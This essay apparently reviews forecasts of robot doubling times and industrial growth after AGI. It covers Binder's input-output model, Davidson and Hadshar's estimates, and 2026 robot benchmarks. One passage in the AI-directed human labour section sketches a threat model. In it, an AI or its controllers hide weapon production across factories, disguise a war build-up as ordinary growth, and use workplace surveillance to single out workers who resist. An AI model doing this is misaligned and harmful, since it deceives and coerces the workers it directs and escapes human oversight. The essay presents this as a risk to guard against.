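Wear lengthens the doubling time. American equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year and buildings lose 2% to 4%, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 technical series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. If the overall loss is 10% a year, the growth rate falls from 0.48 to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

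Davidson and Hadshar make several corrections, but not these two. Their ratio leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect robots to be cheaper than people, and factories that run day and night to more than make up for the remaining cost. They then suppose that better management by AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

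That factor is the weakest part of the calculation. It rests on studies in which the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. Multiplying these gains would give a factor of about six, which Davidson and Hadshar consider too high because new factories are hard to build quickly. Without any gain from AI management, the estimate stays near two years. A single ratio for manufacturing also can't show whether the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories could grow as fast.

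### Robots that pay for themselves

The second method estimates how soon a robot could earn enough to pay for another one. Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoids that can do any physical job and have unlimited AI to direct them. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works around the clock, which triples its output, and is twice as productive per hour as a human, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

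*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar estimate for a $100,000 robot that returns 200% a year. It treats the resulting doubling time as a soft lower bound on growth, since outside investors would pay for more robots long before the first ones had earned the money. Binder's robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Most of the difference between five months and six weeks comes from the price of the robot, and nobody knows yet what a humanoid that can do all this work will cost.

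The payback time underestimates the doubling time because a robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. Companies normally spread that cost over many years of production. If the stock of robots doubled every year, factories would have to be built much faster, and each robot would have to cover far more of the cost. To calculate how much more, Davidson and Hadshar divide the number of years over which a company now spreads the cost by the doubling time. With a ten-year spread, factory costs per robot would be ten times as high for a one-year doubling and five times as high for a two-year doubling.

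A two-year doubling time looks affordable by this measure, since a robot would earn $480,000 in that time. Factory costs are only part of its $100,000 price, but even if they were all of it, five times that amount would be $500,000, and the robot would nearly break even.

Building factories faster also costs more. A factory usually takes one to two years to build, but doubling the stock in five months would mean finishing factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it could be done at all with present technology. Together these costs raise Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less by assuming that AI replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries might make up half the cost of a robot.

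They trust this method less than the first. The main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The appendix also mentions solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Those industries still needed human workers, so a two-year doubling is achievable without full automation, at least for one product at a time.

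Using wages to estimate doubling time has a deeper problem. The first robots might earn as much as the people they replace, but competition among millions of robots would lower their earnings. A robot can also earn back its price without anyone having produced the steel, motors and electricity that the next one needs.

### Von Neumann's growth rate

Binder's model avoids this problem by tracking what industries need from each other. Governments collect this information in input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, records the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the American tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover 402 industries. (His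 technical series uses 398 of them.)

In a 1937 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines. In a year, each can make either a tonne of steel or, given a tonne of steel, another machine. The stock grows fastest when 50 machines make steel and 50 make machines. It then grows at a rate of 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months. Using more machines to make steel would leave some steel unused, while using fewer would leave some machine-makers idle. An estimate that left out the machines needed to make steel would put the doubling time at about eight months, because each machine-maker makes a whole machine a year.

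Binder does the same calculation for the whole economy. Let *x* be a list of how much each industry produces. Its output has four uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *c*

*Ax* is the materials that industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, *B*(d*x*/d*t*) is the new equipment needed for growth, and *c* is what people consume. To find the maximum growth rate, Binder sets *c* to zero and looks for a mix of industries, *v*, that can all grow at the same rate *g*. The equation becomes (*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gBv*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Only one growth rate has a solution with positive output in every industry, and that rate is von Neumann's maximum. In this economy the capital stock and annual output double together, so the result can be compared with the other estimates of the robot doubling time.

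He adds two new industries, one for robots and one for computing, to replace human labour. Robot bodies cost $30,000 each, and one AI server handles the mental work of more than a hundred workers. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times in months, adding one cost at a time.

| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
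| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus human consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would probably fall between the last two columns. Robots could do maintenance faster than people, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. With everything except consumption included, that gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months.

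Consumption affects the doubling time more than any other row in the table. In the article, Binder says an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure probably leaves out the delays and extra resource costs, since the technical model gives 15 to 26 months when consumption slows growth by a little less than half. He expects owners to reinvest more than half, because rivals who did would soon overtake any who didn't.

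The cost of automation matters more than the article implies. The article says even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In the technical version, that increase raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18 with round-the-clock operation. Growth would still be extremely fast, but seven months is a large difference when the estimate is about a year. A $300,000 robot is also plausible, since Binder puts current prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

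Data from other rich countries give similar results. Binder ran a simpler version of the model for 18 of them, with free labour and no delays. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the average doubling time was 1.3 years, and Germany had the longest, at 1.8 years. He could not find reliable data for China, which makes far more of the world's robots, but he expects its doubling time to be somewhat shorter because its production relies more on labour and less on expensive equipment.

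All of these rates apply to an economy already reorganised for growth. Construction would make up about 20% of its output and machinery 17%, compared with 5% and 1% of American output today. Binder expects the reorganisation to take several years, during which overall production would grow more slowly. He shows in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that diverting more of today's output into automated factories would produce many of them sooner but would not change how fast they eventually multiply.

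Binder's model is the best of the three methods because it includes the whole supply chain and accounts for equipment wearing out. But its agreement with Davidson and Hadshar's estimates is only modest extra evidence. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, Davidson commented on Binder's draft, and both analyses use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. A fault in that shared approach would probably affect both.

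### Old steel mills and empty offices

The one-year estimate assumes that robots would use today's production methods. But companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Other methods would make more sense with labour almost free and capital doubling every year. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an economy using only existing or historical technology could double in four to eight months.

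He is most confident about removing what factories have only because people work there, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. If AI and robot crews match the fastest construction times anyone has achieved, this change is enough to bring the doubling time to between nine and ten months. He is less sure about using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The argument for it is that a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of its life the economy will have grown a billionfold and the machine's output will hardly count.

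Old production methods could also shorten the doubling time. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less capital for each tonne of steel. For decades manufacturers have bought more machinery to save labour, which has more than halved the maximum growth rate of a fully automated version of the American economy. When Binder adds a choice of methods from five different years to the other changes in his model, the doubling time falls to between four and five months.

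This is the optimistic end of his range. For many goods, he has to compare old and new production by inflation-adjusted sales rather than by weight or number. I-beams today are much like those from 1947, but many machines have changed too much for the comparison to be very meaningful. He also did not repeat the calculation of how depleted resources would slow growth.

Binder is also much less optimistic about AI management than Davidson and Hadshar. The best tenth of American plants produce roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, but he estimates that better management, research, software and training could close only about a third of the productivity gap between plants. Half of that gain would come from saving labour, which would already be cheap. He finds a modest effect on growth, far smaller than the factor of two to four that brought Davidson and Hadshar's estimate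 down to a year. Binder's own one-year estimate doesn't depend on better management, so it is a sounder basis for the same conclusion.

### How growth could accelerate

With fixed technology, the doubling time would stay the same unless resource limits slowed growth. But manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots and everything needed to make them cost half as much to produce, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

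Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production had to double in other industries for costs to halve. It took between one and ten doublings in chemicals, between one and two and a half in computer hardware, and about three in the economy as a whole. Todd's assumption that each doubling cuts robot costs by 20% almost matches the figure for the whole economy, since three such cuts leave 51% of the original cost. The only estimate for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data.

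Suppose the stock of robots initially doubles in 12 months and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 36 months, the next three take 18 and the three after that take 9. After 63 months, the stock has grown 512-fold. Without improvements in technology, the same growth would take 108 months.

The result is sensitive to the learning rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles. The same 512-fold growth takes 24 months if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, and 84 months if it doubles after every five.

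This pattern cannot continue indefinitely. After doublings that take 36, 18 and 9 months, the next would take 4.5 months, and each later one half as long as the one before. The total never reaches 72 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula predicts an infinite number of robots within six years. It can only describe the early part of an industrial explosion, before physical limits or delays slow the improvement.

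Construction delays would start to matter well before that. Binder gives a simple formula for an economy that makes one product. If capital produces new capital at a rate *A*, but each new unit takes *T* years to start working, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *A*e^(−*gT*). At *A* = 0.8 and no delay, the capital doubles in about 10 months. A one-year delay raises this to 17 months. Halving the cost of the machines cuts the doubling time to 11 months with the delay, compared with 5 months without it.

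Learning curves for robots therefore overstate the acceleration unless factories also become faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar recognise the related problem that robots might become cheap faster than the buildings, power lines and other machines they depend on. Whichever improved most slowly could then hold back the rest.

They also tried to extend the learning curve to its end. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the earth and each needed as much power as a human body, the planet could support about 100 trillion of them, a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids made by 2025. The final doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning rate, so this method barely constrains the final speed.

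### Fruit flies, rats and bacteria

The other argument for doubling times of days or weeks comes from biology. Living things are machines that copy themselves, and some do it quickly. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium, can double in less than ten minutes, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and floating plants of the duckweed family can double their mass in under two days. Bacteria are too simple to be a good model for industry, so Davidson and Hadshar prefer fruit flies. These have brains, respond to their surroundings and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions. Rats are much stronger and more intelligent, and a well-fed population can double in weeks.

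Size probably explains much of the difference. Small things have more surface for their weight, so they can take in materials faster, and their parts travel shorter distances. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the last stage of an industrial explosion to use nanotechnology, very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thinks shrinking ordinary machinery could also make it double faster. He found that machine tools a fifth of their normal size could double in about five weeks and later make full-sized equipment, though he describes his analysis as much cruder than Binder's.

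These examples are very weak evidence about how quickly robots could double. A fruit fly shows that physics allows a complicated object to copy itself in days, but a fly lives on rotting fruit, which already contains most of the molecules it needs, so it does not have to mine ore, smelt metal or etch computer chips. Flies also produce only more flies, while an industrial economy has to make thousands of different products. Nobody knows how to design a machine that can copy itself as quickly as a fly and also make that range of products.

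The estimated doubling time also depends on which animal is used for comparison. Humans are the only living things known to have built an industrial economy, and even our fastest-growing populations take about 20 years to double. Biology gives no reason to rule out a doubling time of weeks with some future technology, but we can't use it to predict whether AI would develop that technology soon after AGI, centuries later or never.

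### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists think growth on this scale is unlikely. Their most important objection is that production is limited by its weakest links. A factory with unlimited doors and wheels can't make more cars than it has engines. Jones and Tonetti, who model automation's past effects on the American economy and simulate its future with AI, assume that every task is essential in this way. In their model, even an infinite amount of some tasks would leave total output finite, because the tasks that machines can't do, or do badly, would limit it.

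Binder replies that people who lost their jobs could do whatever tasks remained. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the entire workforce could move to the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At 14 months per doubling, that would take about five years. He expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The reply works best when the remaining tasks are few and easy to learn. If a third of the work still needed people, output could grow only threefold, which would take less than two years. The freed workers would also need to be in the right places and have the right skills, the problem Lee raised with his Chilean mine and Taiwanese chip factories. If the last 5% of tasks need rare skills, they could slow growth much earlier than Binder's calculation suggests. His tables can't show whether AI would automate those tasks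 within five years, so any answer is a guess about technology.

Some tasks could be left to humans without slowing the growth of robots or weapons. People may always prefer human singers and babysitters, for example, and those services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. That could keep economic growth, as usually measured, well below the growth of physical production. The tasks that could hold back physical production are in mining, construction, machining and repair.

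Another objection comes from growth theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that in neoclassical models, once an economy has caught up with the best available technology, output per person stops rising unless there are new ideas. Binder argues that this holds only when nobody can manufacture workers. An economy that builds its own workers can keep growing by making more of them and of everything else, even without new inventions.

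The economists Trammell and Korinek, at Stanford and the University of Virginia, find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Automating research as well would raise growth further, but automating research alone might not be enough to transform the economy. The main disagreement is therefore about whether production can be fully automated. Binder similarly thinks a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, which "may be right" but is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

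It is also unclear who would want so many machines. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. In the fastest-growing version of Binder's economy, nobody would, because it makes factories, power plants and robots instead of consumer goods. Other readers answered that governments might want such growth for an arms race, or that some owners might want to remake the world to suit their ideology. If the people in control only wanted to live comfortably, they could stop expanding long before they ran out of materials.

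A maximum growth rate is therefore not a forecast. Binder showed that an industrial explosion is possible but said very little about how likely it is, according to someone who reposted his podcast interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. That seems fair. His model supports a doubling time of roughly one to two years if machines can do all the physical work, industry has reorganised and the owners reinvest at least half of what they make. A doubling time of a few months would need production methods that nobody has yet combined, and one of days or weeks would need technology that doesn't exist.

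## How long after AGI would robots number in the millions?

Robots could number in the millions about two or three years after machines become able to do most physical work, and in the tens of millions after roughly four to seven years. Both would probably take longer counting from AGI, because an AI could do all cognitive work before anyone had built robots good enough for physical work.

In a fully automated economy, the number of robots is estimated to double about once a year. At that rate, an initial 50,000 capable robots would grow to only 100,000 after a year. The economy also could not reach that rate immediately, because it mostly produces consumer goods and services, and the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce.

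### From 200,000 a year to 10 million

Suppose factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year when the boom begins, the output Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. Ten million a year is 50 times as many, or about 5.6 doublings. Reaching that rate would take about 5.6 years if annual production doubles every year and 2.8 years if it doubles every six months.

The number of robots in existence follows a slightly different schedule because it depends on total production so far. The table assumes smooth growth and counts only robots made after the start.

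| Milestone | Production doubles every year | Production doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million robots made in total | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 million made in total | 5.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 million made per year | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 billion made per year | 12.3 years | 6.1 years |

Wear would not change these totals much. Todd assumes that a robot working day and night lasts three years. With production doubling every year, about seven-eighths of all the robots ever made would be less than three years old.

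The share of output that owners reinvest matters far more. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the doubling time implicitly assumes that owners reinvest everything, as one of the two acknowledged in reply to a reader. Today's economy reinvests about a fifth of its output. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long, so 5.6 doublings would take 28 years instead of 5.6 years. Robot makers could still grow faster than the rest of the economy for a while by outbidding other industries for machines and materials.

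In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the sceptical side expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. This is less sceptical than it sounds, because even if production started at 200,000 robots a year and doubled every year, it would take 8.4 years to make a total of 100 million and 11.8 years to make a billion. The two sides disagree more about when a prototype that can replace a human worker will exist.

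### Why the first doubling is the slowest

Binder has modelled how today's economy could turn into one that grows as fast as possible. He begins with a simple version in which investors divert part of the country's output into automated factories, and those factories reinvest everything they make:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

*K* is the capital in the automated factories, *g* is their maximum growth rate, *Y* is the existing economy's output and *s* is the share of that output that investors divert to the factories. The United States spends about 13% of its output on buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went into automated factories, total output would double in about five years. If investors diverted only 0.1% of output, doubling would take about twelve years. The delay is only about seven years because the factories double about once a year, and starting with 1/130 as much money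 sets them back seven doublings. Limiting investment would therefore delay an industrial explosion but not prevent one.

The full model divides the American economy into 71 sectors because the more detailed tables, with about 400 industries, made the calculation too slow. Each sector can produce only as much as its existing factories and machines allow. A planner decides which sectors to expand, but must keep supplying people with everything they consume today and leave net exports unchanged. The model holds technology fixed, except that robots and AI have replaced human workers.

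Binder measures progress by energy production because every industry needs energy and it is the slowest essential sector to expand. Energy is already a large part of the economy, and power plants need a lot of capital. Production of machinery and metals could double within months because the United States makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would require.

| Energy production compared with today | Today's operating hours, no construction delays | Round-the-clock operation, no delays | Round-the-clock operation, half-year delays, half of output invested |
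|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Four times as much | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| Eight times as much | 7.7 years | 4.9 years | No figure given |

Even with full reinvestment, energy production does not double within the first two years. Binder's central estimate is that the first doubling takes about four years and the second takes another two. By then the economy makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, and it grows at nearly its maximum rate.

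The model lets the planner demolish the country's existing buildings and machines and reuse the parts, but this brings the first doubling forward by a few months at most. Much of the country's capital is housing, which is of no use for making robots, and people still need most of the rest. Investing more also stops helping once investment exceeds about 70% of output, because the limit is then how fast the sectors that make machines and buildings can expand.

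The number of robots in use grows from almost none to more than 20 million by about the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth, assuming each robot costs $30,000. Binder's essay, however, describes the rise to tens of millions as a rise in robot production. These figures also assume that new factories start working as soon as someone pays for them. Construction delays push back the doubling of energy production by more than a year, so they would probably delay the robots too.

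The model finds the fastest path that its assumptions allow. Real investors would not coordinate as well as a planner who knows what every industry will need, so growth would be slower with the same technology. Better technology than the model assumes could make growth faster. The economy may also have shifted towards automation and machinery before AGI arrives, which would shorten the time from AGI to millions of robots.

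The model's largest omission is the time needed for the research that would create AI and robot workers. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder said he assumes this research is already complete, and that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. If AGI arrived five years before robots could do most physical jobs, the 20 million robots in Binder's model would come about nine years after AGI.

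### The guess of a billion robots a year

A commenter on Todd's post expected far faster growth, guessing that the world would make a billion humanoids a year "within about a year of ASI". The guess counts from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is more capable than AGI. The commenter called the estimates "wild guesses" but found growth faster than this easier to imagine than slower growth.

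Increasing production from 200,000 robots a year to a billion a year takes 12.3 doublings, so production would have to double every month to get there in about a year. The commenter started from 10,000 a year, which would require doubling about every three weeks.

The guess builds on a scenario without superintelligence, in which people treat humanoid robots as the key to winning a war and production grows tenfold every year for five years, a 100,000-fold increase in total. By comparison, American warplane production grew about 105-fold between 1939 and 1944. Todd broadly agreed with the scenario, but replied that tenfold annual growth for five years "sounds like a lot" and that wartime factories had not quite managed it.

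The commenter then argued that superintelligence should speed this up at least fivefold, because Elon Musk's company SpaceX seems to work about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, and a superintelligence should have at least as large an advantage over Musk. Todd also found a fivefold speed-up plausible, which would shorten five years to one. In his post, he guessed that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history.

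The comparison between rocket companies is weak evidence for this, because a company that works unusually fast can buy parts from suppliers who already have the capacity to make them. If every robot factory expanded at once, the suppliers would have to expand just as quickly, along with the mines and toolmakers that supply them. A reader of Todd's newsletter made a similar point about car plants, which have whole regions of smaller factories around them making motors, pumps and seats. The reader thought robots would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production.

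In the commenter's more specific scenario, a superintelligence studies the data that car and robot companies have collected and, within a week, produces a plan to refit existing factories. People carry out the plan in six months, and production reaches a million robots a year. If factories were already making 200,000 a year, this would be a fivefold increase, which is very fast, but some wartime industries grew almost that much in a year. To reach a billion by the end of the year, production would have to grow another thousandfold in the remaining six months, doubling every 18 days. The scenario includes no account of how that would happen, so it is a better argument for a million robots a year than for a billion.

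### AI-directed human labour

AI could raise physical production before robots were good enough to replace people. Davidson and Hadshar call this stage AI-directed human labour and expect it to come first, because it requires advances only in cognitive ability. Manual workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch and advise them as they worked. It would also use the data to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

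Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three rough factors. They take a twofold gain from better workers and a threefold gain from better-run firms, both also used in their doubling-time estimate, then double the result because people who lose office jobs to AI would move into manual work. The product is 12, which they round to a tenfold increase "within a few years".

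The first two factors probably overlap, since the best firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers. The best firms may also have better equipment, which other firms cannot get through advice. The third factor is easier to defend. New workers would normally need new machines, but former office workers could run night shifts on machines that now stand idle, if they were willing. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that regulation and people's limited ability to adapt could slow the whole stage.

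David Manheim, another commentator on AI, raised the opposite objection. Davidson and Hadshar assume that workers' productivity follows a normal distribution, but Manheim thinks a few workers may be many times better than average. If AI could make everyone as good as those few, the gain would be much larger. But AI might not be able to pass on exceptional skill through an earpiece, and many workers cannot go faster than the machines they operate.

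A tenfold gain in a few years is also hard to reconcile with Binder's results. In his model, energy production takes five to eight years to grow eightfold, even with robots doing all the work. Human workers could reach ten times today's output sooner only if AI greatly reduced the energy needed for each product. A twofold or threefold gain seems more realistic.

Even that could be enough to build a very large arsenal, especially of small drones, which people can already make by the million. An AI or small group directing the workforce would not need to wait for robots, but it would need the workers' cooperation. Binder thinks the early boom might draw more people into factories, so for a while an attacker could depend on more workers than before.

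Those workers might not know what they were helping to build. An AI planning the work could split a weapon's production among many factories so that nobody saw the whole design. It might not need to make any weapons in the early years. In Binder's model, a planner who ultimately wants as much as possible of one product does best to expand the whole economy first and switch to that product only near the end. A build-up intended for war could therefore look like an ordinary industrial boom for years.

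The cameras and microphones that make workers more productive would also let whoever controlled the AI identify people who were organising a strike or asking what a part was for. This could weaken workers' ability to resist. While the attacker still needs workers, governments could reduce this risk by limiting what employers record and who can see it.

That period would end gradually as robots took over people's work. Twenty million robots working around the clock could put in as many hours as about 84 million people on 40-hour weeks. An attacker who controlled that many capable robots in the United States could probably do without most of the country's factory workers, but might still need the specialists who repair the machines.

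## Would robot skill and hardware still hold things back after AGI?

Robot skill and hardware would probably still slow the automation of physical work after AGI, but nobody knows for how long. An AI could match people at every desk job before robots can do most physical work. To replace a worker, a robot needs software that chooses the right movement at each moment, hands and senses that can carry it out, and a body that lasts long enough to be worth building. AGI should help with the software soonest, because developers can copy improvements to every robot at once. Better hands and joints still have to be designed, tested and manufactured.

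### Ten years or fifty?

In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagreed by decades about when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen. Cotra had earlier called 5 to 10 years plausible in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026).

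Cotra thinks that software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, as it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. On Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that once AI has taken over AI research, it will learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mainly be manufacturing enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

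Lee also doubts the hardware, because he thinks robots are still far behind people at handling objects, use too much energy and break too often. He expects deployment to be slow even when the technology works. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well and seemed to need no major breakthrough, yet they are still not everywhere. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

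Both forecasts are measured from 2026, so they don't directly give the length of the delay after AGI. Lee's comes closer because, according to Cotra, Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, which suggests he thinks the physical side could take decades longer. Cotra's forecast also includes the possibility that a superintelligence invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which has little to do with humanoids. Some of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from a disagreement about how fast a very intelligent AI could invent new technology.

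Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She would also like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which counts slightly against him, but most of those robots were used for entertainment, research or producing training data.

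### What robots could do in 2026

Companies' robot videos are weak evidence because the companies choose what to show. A developer's own trials are better evidence if they report the failures. In *X-World* (2026), a robot-control system succeeded in 98 of 120 attempts at six tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting objects in a drawer. For comparison, the developers tested π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, which succeeded in 54.

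Outside researchers have set harder tests. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot. The researchers trained a separate version of each model for each robot, so each version had to learn six tasks. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems in September and October 2026. In one part, local evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks from whatever was available. In the other, five of the systems first trained on 100 demonstrations of each task that people had recorded on the same robot in the same place.

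| Test | Conditions | Best success rate | π0.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X-World*, by the system's developers | 6 tasks, 20 attempts each | 82% | 45% |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 tasks, 10 attempts each | 13% | 13% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, no training on the task | Improvised tasks at 124 sites | At most 13% for any type of task | 13% or less |
| Same study, after 100 demonstrations, robot arms | 15 tasks, 25 attempts each | 82–94%, depending on the arm | 78–94% |
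| Same study, after 100 demonstrations, humanoid | 5 tasks, 25 attempts each | 0% | 0% |

The results for π0.5 range from 0% to 94%, so a success rate means little without the conditions. In the *RoboDojo* trials, it stacked bowls in six of ten attempts, but neither it nor the other nine models could insert a charger. A model can also do well at one task and fail at a similar one. After training on the demonstrations, one model in *RoboColosseum* opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but, with the same arm, never put a marker pen in its holder.

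Without training on the task, the systems completed 31% of the tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but only 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. Some of the researchers had helped build MolmoAct2, one of the models tested, so the study isn't wholly independent. But even MolmoAct2 succeeded in only 6% to 13% of attempts, depending on the type of task.

Familiar surroundings seem to matter a lot. When Chen's team changed the lighting, background and clutter in a computer simulation, the best overall model's score fell by 93%. Many models also failed to notice their own mistakes. They often tried to push a key into its lock when they had not lined it up. An assembly line can give a robot the same task in the same place thousands of times, but a mechanic often meets a fault that looks different from the last one.

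The same experiments suggest that the main problem was control rather than hardware. Expert human operators controlling the *RoboDojo* robots remotely succeeded at all 18 tasks every time. In the humanoid experiment, no model completed any of the five tasks, which included carrying a box and loading a washing machine, yet people wearing a virtual reality headset had recorded 100 demonstrations of each on the same kind of robot. The hardware was therefore good enough for these tasks, as Cotra would expect. It might not be good enough for others, since researchers can only record demonstrations of tasks that an operator can make the robot do.

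Robots are also slow. In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a test by an employee of a robotics company, the best of four publicly available models took about seven times as long per operation as a person controlling a robot remotely. Running nonstop for a week, such a robot would do about as much as the remote operator does in 24 hours of work. That might be acceptable in a warehouse if the robot were cheap, but it would be a serious handicap in a battle or on an assembly line that has to keep moving.

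### Does general intelligence give an AI control of robots?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Doing all those jobs would already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Operating a machine remotely is itself a remote job, so an AI that could not do it would not meet a strict definition of AGI.

Three of the systems that Nguyen's team tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, are general AI models rather than specialised robot models. In 901 direct comparisons, the general models got further with the task 394 times and the specialised ones 265 times, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 to 12 percentage points more of the task than the specialised models, while Grok completed less. The general models could compete with models built for robots, which supports Binder's view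 that progress in AI carries over to robotics.

Companies already use general models for advanced mathematics and programming, but the same models usually fail at tidying a table. If "AGI" means an AI that can do nearly all office work, its control of robots could still be years behind. If it means an AI that can do every remote job, much of the delay in robot control will already have passed when AGI arrives. Two forecasters could therefore give different delays after AGI while expecting useful robots in the same year.

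### Hands without a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks developers are training humanoids on the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he predicts that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the enormous sums investors are spending to train them.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory that show how much they matter. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb. She fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

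Brooks's main argument is that robots lack the touch data they need to learn dexterity. Speech recognition, image recognition and language models were all trained on huge collections of data, and people already had good ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and text. For example, engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound signal a distant listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch. When Brooks wrote, the companies Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids mostly on video of people at work, which shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

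Brooks has a commercial interest in this question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. His claim is also narrower than his title suggests. When a reader proposed combining cameras with other sensors, such as ultrasound, he replied that he was arguing only against learning from ordinary video alone. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she could not do the manual work of a factory or hospital, and that nobody without touch can find the right object in a bag by feel.

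Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remotely operated machines since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Industry could also redesign the work, for example by building a drill into a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't need fingers to pull a trigger.

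These examples show that a patient operator can do a lot with poor hands. They are less convincing about cost because, as Binder says, remote operation was worthwhile only when a person could not be there. Someone who uses a split hook may also have another hand to help. But Denain and Rivière note that robots have already done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full human dexterity. Even Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though perhaps only after machines were fitted with bigger knobs.

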